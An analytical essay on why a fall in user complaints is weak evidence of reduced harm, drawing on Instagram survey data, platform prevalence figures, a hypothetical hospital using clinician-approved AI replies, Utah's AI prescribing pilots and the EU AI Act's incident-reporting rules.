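A survey reaches people who had a problem and didn't report it. Arturo Béjar led Facebook's user safety work until 2015 and returned to the company in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. In October 2021, he wrote to the company's leaders that 51% of people surveyed had a bad experience on Instagram every week. According to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023), his statement to the US Senate, only 1% of those people reported the content, and only 2% of those who did got it taken down. Out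 of 10,000 users, that makes 5,100 with a bad experience in a week, 51 who report it and about one who gets the content removed.

The survey behind these figures became an exhibit in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, as the company is now called. It had 237,923 participants, according to CrisisTalk. According to the slides, Instagram (2024), a random sample of users answered questions in June and July 2021 about five issues each, drawn at random from 22. For each issue, they said whether it had happened to them in the last seven days, earlier or never. Those who had a recent problem then answered further questions about one of their issues, including what they had done about it. The most common response was to block or mute the account, followed by closing Instagram, and neither leaves a report.

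The exact share of people with at least one recent problem was 51.6%. This is not a harm rate, because the 22 issues included app crashes, too many advertisements and too few people seeing one's posts, as well as bullying and unwanted sexual advances. Few people would report seeing too many advertisements, so the reporting rate for serious harm may be well above 1%. The 51.6% also understates how many people had at least one of the 22 issues, because each person was asked about fewer than a quarter of them.

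A large sample doesn't protect a survey from other mistakes. Researchers first found that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, but later revised this to 13%. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a 2025 deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic", according to Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026). According to the court filing that contained his remarks, nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images.

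Mosseri has a point about absolute levels, because people forget, misread questions and report last month's events as last week's. But a comparison between two groups who answer the same question at the same time can still be reliable despite many of these errors, provided that both groups make the same ones. Instagram made such a comparison possible by also surveying a "holdout" group, users from whom it had withheld recent changes. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. People with the changes were less likely to have seen disturbing violent images or to have had trouble posting, but they had more concerns about privacy.

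Surveys and audits can also disagree because they measure different things. Bejar writes that, in his earlier years at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically break the rules. In half of the experiences that teenagers found most intense, outside observers saw nothing wrong with the content. An assessor who doesn't know the history between two pupils may not see that a message is cruel. But an assessor can see that a dose is wrong when the patient may not notice.

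This limits what surveys can show about the invented service. A patient can say that she found a mistake and told nobody, which helps show how often people report what they notice, but she can't mention a mistake she never noticed. Suppose approval cuts harmful replies from 200 to 80 and the share that recipients notice from 50% to 40%. A perfect survey of every patient would find 100 noticed errors before and 32 after, a fall of 68%, although harmful replies fell by only 60%. That is much closer than the 84% fall in the complaints log, but it still overstates the improvement. Asking patients factual questions, such as what dose they now take, and checking the answers against the chart would find some of the errors they overlooked.

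Surveys also take patients' time, and measuring a rare harm requires many responses. If 32 in 10,000 patients noticed an error, a survey with 2,000 responses would find about six of them, and probably some patients who wrongly thought the reply they received contained a mistake.

Bejar wants regulators to make companies run such surveys continuously and publish the results every quarter. He also wants figures on how many people start to report something and at which step they give up. A hospital could easily collect these figures from its own complaints form, and they show one part of the reporting probability directly. The form's design can greatly affect how many people finish. When his team began work on a tool for teenagers, 11% of those aged 13 and 14 completed it. By the end, 82% completed a version that had more steps but covered a wider range of problems. The number of reports that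 staff had to review still fell after the team added options that matched teenagers' experience, such as saying that someone was being annoying. A manager who watched only that number would not have known that more teenagers were completing the form.

### Randomising approval and what people are told about it

Approval changes the text recipients get and often what they know about who checked it. A randomised trial can separate these two effects by giving one group of patients unreviewed replies, another approved replies without a notice, and a third approved replies with a notice that a doctor reviewed them. The table shows the expected number of justified reports per 10,000 replies under two of the explanations that fit the invented service's log.

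| Group | Reviewers catch 60%, notice cuts reporting from 10% to 4% | Reviewers catch 20%, notice cuts reporting from 10% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No approval, no notice | 20 | 20 |
| Approval, no notice | 8 | 16 |
| Approval and notice | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The two cases differ only in the middle row, which an ordinary before-and-after comparison leaves out. Dividing the middle row by the first gives the share of harmful drafts that reviewers missed, and dividing the last row by the middle one gives the effect of the notice on reporting. The hospital doesn't need a fourth group that gets unreviewed replies with a false notice saying a doctor reviewed them.

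Even in this trial, reports alone can mislead. If reviewers remove mainly the glaring errors, reports in the second group fall by more than harm does, even without a notice. Relying on reports also requires larger samples. Distinguishing 20 reports per 10,000 replies from 8 takes about 15,000 replies in each group, and distinguishing 8 from 3.2 takes about 38,000. Assessors who judged the replies directly could compare the first two groups with 1,500 replies in each, because they would see all of the harmful replies instead of the tenth that patients report.

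The first group is also the hardest to justify, because it would receive 200 harmful replies per 10,000, compared with 80 in the second group. A hospital that expected this could hardly assign patients to the first group. The hospital could limit the trial to low-risk messages, such as those about appointments, but the results might not apply to questions about medicines. If it can't introduce approval everywhere at once, it could randomly choose which clinics start first and use the later ones for comparison.

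Assessors can measure the catch rate without exposing anyone to unreviewed drafts by judging a random sample of drafts together with the replies that clinicians made from them. This works because the model produces the same drafts whether or not a clinician will check them. Out of 1,500 drafts, about 30 would be harmful. If 12 of those were still harmful when sent, the catch rate would be 60%, with an interval of about 42% to 75%. Comparing the drafts with the replies also reveals any errors that clinicians introduced. The assessors should use old drafts, because anyone who finds a harmful draft before it is sent has to step in.

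The effect of the notice is easier to test in a randomised trial because every patient's reply gets the same review. But withholding the notice from some patients may break a hospital's promises to them or a legal duty to disclose the use of AI. A hospital in that position could compare two truthful notices, one that names the doctor who reviewed the message and one that also asks the patient to point out mistakes.

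Researchers could study the first step in the reporting chain, noticing an error, by showing volunteers replies to an imaginary patient, some with planted errors, and varying whether a doctor's name appears underneath. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who notice an error would take about 385 people in each group. Such an experiment is cheap and harms nobody, but it can't show whether real patients would complain about a doctor they have to see again.

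### Published prevalence figures

Large platforms publish the results of their own audits. YouTube's "violative view rate" is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules, which the company estimates by having reviewers judge a sample. Meta's "prevalence" figures are also based on views. These measures are estimates of h weighted by exposure, and they don't depend on user reports.

Figures based on share of views can make a common experience look rare. Facebook's 2021 figure for hate speech was 5 in every 10,000 views. If hate speech were spread evenly, a person who sees 2,000 items a week would see one such item on average, and her chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.9995^2000, or 63%. At 500 items a week, it would be 22%. Some people see far more hate speech than others, but a company can still truthfully report that 0.05% of views break a rule in a week when a large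 share of its users encounter the problem.

Prevalence also depends on what the company counts. Bejar complains that Meta answered reports of harm by talking about prevalence, and that there was a "material gap" between its narrow definition and what people experienced. A message that frightens a teenager without breaking a rule is not counted. If a company narrows a rule, prevalence can fall without any change in what people see.

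AI developers can sample conversations in the same way, but how often a subject comes up is a poor measure of harm. To estimate how many conversations about suicide or self-harm chatbots had handled badly, Mengesha and colleagues needed both the number of such conversations and the share that went wrong. A developer that publishes only the first number shows how many users are in distress, but not how often its chatbot responded badly. For a service where each reply has one reader, the equivalent of prevalence is the share of signed replies that independent assessors judge harmful.

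Outsiders also need a way to check such figures. In August 2026, Meta settled a case about harm to teenagers with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia, while denying the allegations. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data to check that the company makes the agreed changes. The auditor can take concerns straight to a committee of attorneys general, and Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently must keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data.

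## When a fall in reports is good evidence of a fall in harm

An organisation with only a complaints log can still learn something from a fall in reports if it checks how it collected them. It can do many of these checks using only records it already has.

### Seven conditions to test

| Condition | What happens if it fails | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation states what it divides reports by, and exposure is comparable | Fewer outputs, readers or days to complain make harm seem to fall; growth hides a real fall | Counts of outputs and readers; the same time limit for complaints in both periods |
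| The reporting probability, q, is stable, or its fall has a known limit | A fall in q exaggerates the improvement; a rise hides it | Audits of both periods, repeat reports, or a randomised trial of the notice |
| The form, the channels and the definition of harm stayed the same | A harder form or narrower definition exaggerates the improvement; an easier form or wider definition hides it | A dated list of changes; the share of people who finish the form; old reports re-sorted under the new definition |
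| The count includes complaints sent to the people who signed | Leaving them out exaggerates the improvement | A search of all complaints against the list of AI-drafted outputs, for both periods |
| Mistaken reports are few, or someone measures them | A steady number hides part of a real fall; a drop in mistaken reports looks like an improvement | The same people check reports from both periods without knowing the dates |
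| Recipients can notice the harm in question | The log shows little about harms they can't notice, and exaggerates the improvement if reviewers stop mainly obvious errors | Planted errors shown to volunteers; separate counts for each kind of error |
| The "before" period was not a spike | Reports would have fallen anyway, which exaggerates the improvement | A year or more of earlier counts; a similar group without approval |

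Many collections of incidents do not meet the first condition. Dai and colleagues assume that the database's administrator knows the make-up of the whole group that used the system, such as all applicants for a loan. They exclude catalogues of AI accidents and use only databases of people's experiences with a specific system.

Exposure also depends on how long people have had to complain about a reply. If half of all complaints take more than a month to arrive, last month's replies will seem about twice as safe as they are. The organisation can avoid this by counting only complaints that arrive within, say, 60 days of a reply, and leaving out replies that are less than 60 days old.

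Patients notice some kinds of error much more easily than others, so a fall in complaints can be good evidence about one kind and weak evidence about another.

The hospital director whose complaints fell from 40 to 20 a month could run several of these tests in a few days. Suppose she finds that complaints averaged 32 a month over the previous year, and that the 40 came from the bad month that prompted the new rule. She also checks every complaint against the list of AI drafts and finds six more a month that staff had filed under individual doctors. The fall is now from 32 to 26, or 19%. If patients had become 19% less likely to report harm, that alone would explain the fall.

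Similar corrections would weaken the invented service's result much less. If its earlier average was 16 reports rather than 20, and a search turned up one more complaint a month, reports would have fallen from 16 to 4.2. Reporting would have to drop by a factor of 3.8 to explain that fall.

### Three uses of reports

A log that fails most of these tests can still be useful, because some uses of reports demand much less than others.

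Finding new kinds of problem is the least demanding use of user reports. One justified complaint is enough to reveal that the AI system confuses two medicines with similar names. If the system makes the same mistake k times, and each mistake has probability q of being reported, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)^k. When q is 2%, a hundred such mistakes have an 87% chance of producing a report. But if q falls from 10% to 2%, the first report comes, on average, with the fiftieth mistake instead of the tenth, so forty more patients receive the error before the problem is discovered.

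Reports can track changes in harm only if the share of harmful replies that users report stays stable, though that share can be low. If patients report one harmful reply in fifty both before and after approval is introduced, and justified complaints halve, then harm has also halved, apart from chance variation.

Estimating the level of harm requires a value for q, and the answer is very sensitive to it. Dai and colleagues give a version of this calculation for groups:

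rate of harm in the group = (β − γ_F) ÷ (γ_T − γ_F)

Here β is the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population. γ_T and γ_F are the reporting rates of harmed and unharmed members of the group, each divided by the population's average reporting rate. In the paper's example, β is 1.5, unharmed members report at the average rate and harmed members report at twice that rate, so the rate of harm is 0.5 ÷ 1, or 50%. If harmed members instead reported at eleven times the average rate, the same β would give a rate of harm of 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%.

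### Why a target for fewer reports can backfire

Suppose a hospital offers a manager a bonus for halving complaints about AI replies. The expected number of justified complaints is N·h·q, where N is the number of replies, h is the share that cause harm, and q is the chance that a harm is reported. The manager can therefore earn the bonus by halving either h or q, and halving q takes much less work. Having clinicians spend two more minutes on each of 10,000 replies a month would take 333 hours, while adding two pages to the complaints form would take an afternoon. Extra steps of this kind sharply reduced complaints at Facebook.

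The manager might reduce complaints without being dishonest. She could have sensible reasons for asking patients to raise problems with their doctor first, or for merging two forms into one. But the bonus rewards her for changes that happen to discourage complaints and penalises her for making the form easier to find. The hospital also loses warnings that would have helped it fix the system, so harm may rise while she meets her target.

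A target for the harm rate in a random audit is harder to meet this way, especially if someone outside her department draws the sample. The hospital could still set her a target for handling complaints, such as how quickly staff investigate them.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets companies try out AI tools under relaxed state rules, has considered a similar incentive. Its clinical agreements define when an AI tool must stop and hand a patient to a human. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must treat these handoffs as the tool working correctly, and the office writes agreements so that a company "gains nothing by escalating less".

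Companies running the office's "care pathway" pilots, in which an AI tool diagnoses and treats a narrow set of conditions, must, however, report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI can then no longer act alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. This protects patients, but it also gives the company a reason to classify a borderline event as mild. Outside auditors and academic health organisations examine the pilots' decision logs, which gives Utah some protection against such misclassification.

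### The Utah acne pilot

Nolla Health, a start-up, began one of these pilots on 5 October 2026. Patients pay $4.99, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI analyses the photographs and recommends a treatment. It may prescribe only creams and other topical medicines for milder acne, and must block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

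Physicians review less as the pilot goes on. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. Other descriptions differ slightly. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the second stage covers about 500 further patients. In the state office's general description of these pilots, two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, and monthly audits cover at least 10% of cases in the last.

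The pilot therefore reverses the usual comparison, because it starts with human approval and Nolla then withdraws it. The table shows the expected results under invented assumptions. Each patient gets one prescription, 2% of the AI's recommendations are harmful, and patients report 10% of the harm that reaches them. Each physician independently catches a third of the harmful recommendations, which is roughly the catch rate in the experiment by Biro and colleagues. Two physicians review each case in the first stage, one reviews each case in the second, and one reviews a 10% sample in the third.

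| Stage | Patients | Harmful prescriptions sent | Justified complaints | Harmful recommendations physicians find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sending | 100 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| Review afterwards | 400 | 8 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| Sample | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 0.7 |

Complaints provide almost no information about harm in the first stage. The chance of receiving none is 91%. It would still be 82% if the physicians approved everything without reading it, and 64% if the AI were five times as harmful and the physicians reviewed as before. In all three cases, the company would most likely receive no complaints from its first 100 patients.

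There is a 45% chance that the second stage also brings no complaints, even though patients now receive harmful prescriptions at more than twice the earlier rate. The physicians find more than three times as many problems as patients report, but only after the prescriptions have gone out.

In the third stage, complaints reveal more individual problems than the physicians do, because the physicians' sample leaves out 900 of the 1,000 patients. Complaints could also be better at tracking change. Suppose 1,000 patients join each month and a software update doubles the harm rate to 4%. Over six months, justified complaints would rise from about 12 to 24, which would seldom happen by chance alone. The number of harmful prescriptions the physicians find would rise from 4 to 8, which could easily happen by chance. If the physicians caught 90% of the harmful prescriptions in their sample, they would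 detect the change about as reliably as the complaints do.

To estimate the level of harm, Utah needs the sample rather than the complaints. If 12 of 600 sampled prescriptions are harmful and physicians catch only 4, they will put the rate at 0.7% instead of 2% unless somebody has measured their catch rate. Nolla must also review every reported adverse event immediately, but it should keep those cases out of the sample. Patients have already singled them out as bad, so including them would make the harm rate look too high.

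#### What agreement between physicians and the AI can show

To move beyond the first stage, a pilot of this kind needs at least 95% agreement between the physicians and the AI, and no case in which the AI failed to stop when it should have. High agreement can mean that the AI is good or that the physicians defer to it. If two physicians each independently catch a third of the AI's errors, together they catch five-ninths of them. An AI that was wrong 9% of the time would then reach 95% agreement, provided the physicians objected to nothing else.

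A perfect record on the cases where the AI must stop can also be weak evidence. If only 20 patients should have triggered a stop and the AI stopped for all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, by the exact calculation that the rule of three approximates. And if a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, the physicians who review her case may not find out either.

Comparing two physicians' objections gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. If one objects to six prescriptions, the other to five, and three of these are the same, capture–recapture gives an estimated total of 6 × 5 ÷ 3 = 10 errors. The physicians found eight different ones, so both missed about two. This works only if neither physician sees the other's decision first, and the total is too low if both overlook the same subtle errors.

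In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish quarterly how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, alongside how often humans disagree with each other. The second figure makes the first much easier to interpret. If two dermatologists working separately disagree on 12% of acne cases but reviewers disagree with the AI on only 3%, the reviewers may be approving whatever it recommends.

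#### Which conditions the pilot meets

Nolla's monthly reports include the number of patients it has served, so the office can calculate complaints per patient. The office should also compare complaints over equal periods of treatment, since a patient who joined last week has had little time to find out whether her cream works.

The probability that a patient reports a harm may change less between stages than it would in a hospital that had just introduced sign-off. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name at every stage, even if no physician saw it beforehand. Weekly check-ins should also bring out problems patients wouldn't bother to complain about. But if Nolla later asked about side effects less often, reports could fall without any change in patients' skin.

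A patient will notice if her face burns, but she may not realise that her rash was misdiagnosed as acne. Complaints and check-ins are unlikely to reveal that mistake quickly, though a physician looking at her photographs might.

Complaints could easily end up in the wrong place. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy takes general concerns itself, but sends complaints about a practitioner's conduct to the state's licensing division and those about deceptive business practices to another division. A patient who sees a doctor's name on a bad prescription may go to the licensing division, so the office would have to combine these files with Nolla's own. Under the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), outside auditors who validate the results get only de-identified records, so they could match complaints to prescriptions only if both carried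 the same code. The agreement also bars Nolla from excluding liability for harm in its terms of service, which removes one reason for patients to think complaining is pointless.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how little an absence of reports may prove. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. About three months after it went live, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, so the lack of reports couldn't show how safe the AI would be without review. The office said it needed more time before drawing firm conclusions. Doctronic's analysis of cases where clinicians disagreed with the AI was more informative, and no case in it was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

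The office and Doctronic had also agreed to start with core safety measures and add others later, so totals from different months may not cover the same things. They later changed the rule for moving to the second phase to require 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines. The original rule required only 250 prescriptions of any kind, which the AI could have reached largely with a few common medicines.

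### The EU's rules on monitoring and serious incidents

A legal duty to report could remove some of the reasons incidents go unreported, because a company has to report an incident even if the patient never complains. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to notify national authorities of serious incidents (Latham & Watkins). The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025).

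The word "indirectly" matters when people sign off on AI outputs, because a wrong draft hurts a patient only after a clinician has approved it. But if the hospital records the event as the clinician's mistake, the provider may never learn that its system wrote the draft. The count of incidents will then be too low, for the same reason as the count in the hospital's own AI log.

The definition of harm may also change. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of its terms undefined or vague. According to Hunton, another law firm, the European Commission published draft guidance to clarify them, with examples of incidents that include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime. If companies come to read "serious harm" more narrowly, reports will fall even if patients are harmed as much as before.

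Serious incidents are also too rare to show much about a single system. If a system causes six a year and its provider learns of a third of them, the authorities can expect two reports a year. Even if the system's safety never changed, they would receive none in about one year in seven. A cream that only irritates a patient's face would presumably not count as a serious incident.

The timetable makes early trends even harder to interpret. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. Obligations for high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products as a safety component, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's summary.

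The start date for incident reporting itself is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, whereas Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* says that article applies from 2 August 2026. But Chapter III also contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little to apply to until those rules take effect. Reports will then rise from almost none simply because the duty has begun, so the first year will be a poor baseline for later ones.

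Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

As adopted in 2024, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life, rather than just wait for reports, and to use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data can come from organisations that use the system or from other sources. A provider could therefore ask hospitals for the number of drafts, clinicians' corrections and the results of random audits, which would supply a denominator for the reports and an independent measure of harm.

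But the article does not specify random audits, and the Commission's Omnibus proposal dropped the plan to prescribe a common format for monitoring. A provider may try to comply by tracking how often clinicians edit its drafts and how many complaints hospitals pass on. Both numbers could fall because the drafts improved, or because clinicians and patients stopped looking for mistakes.
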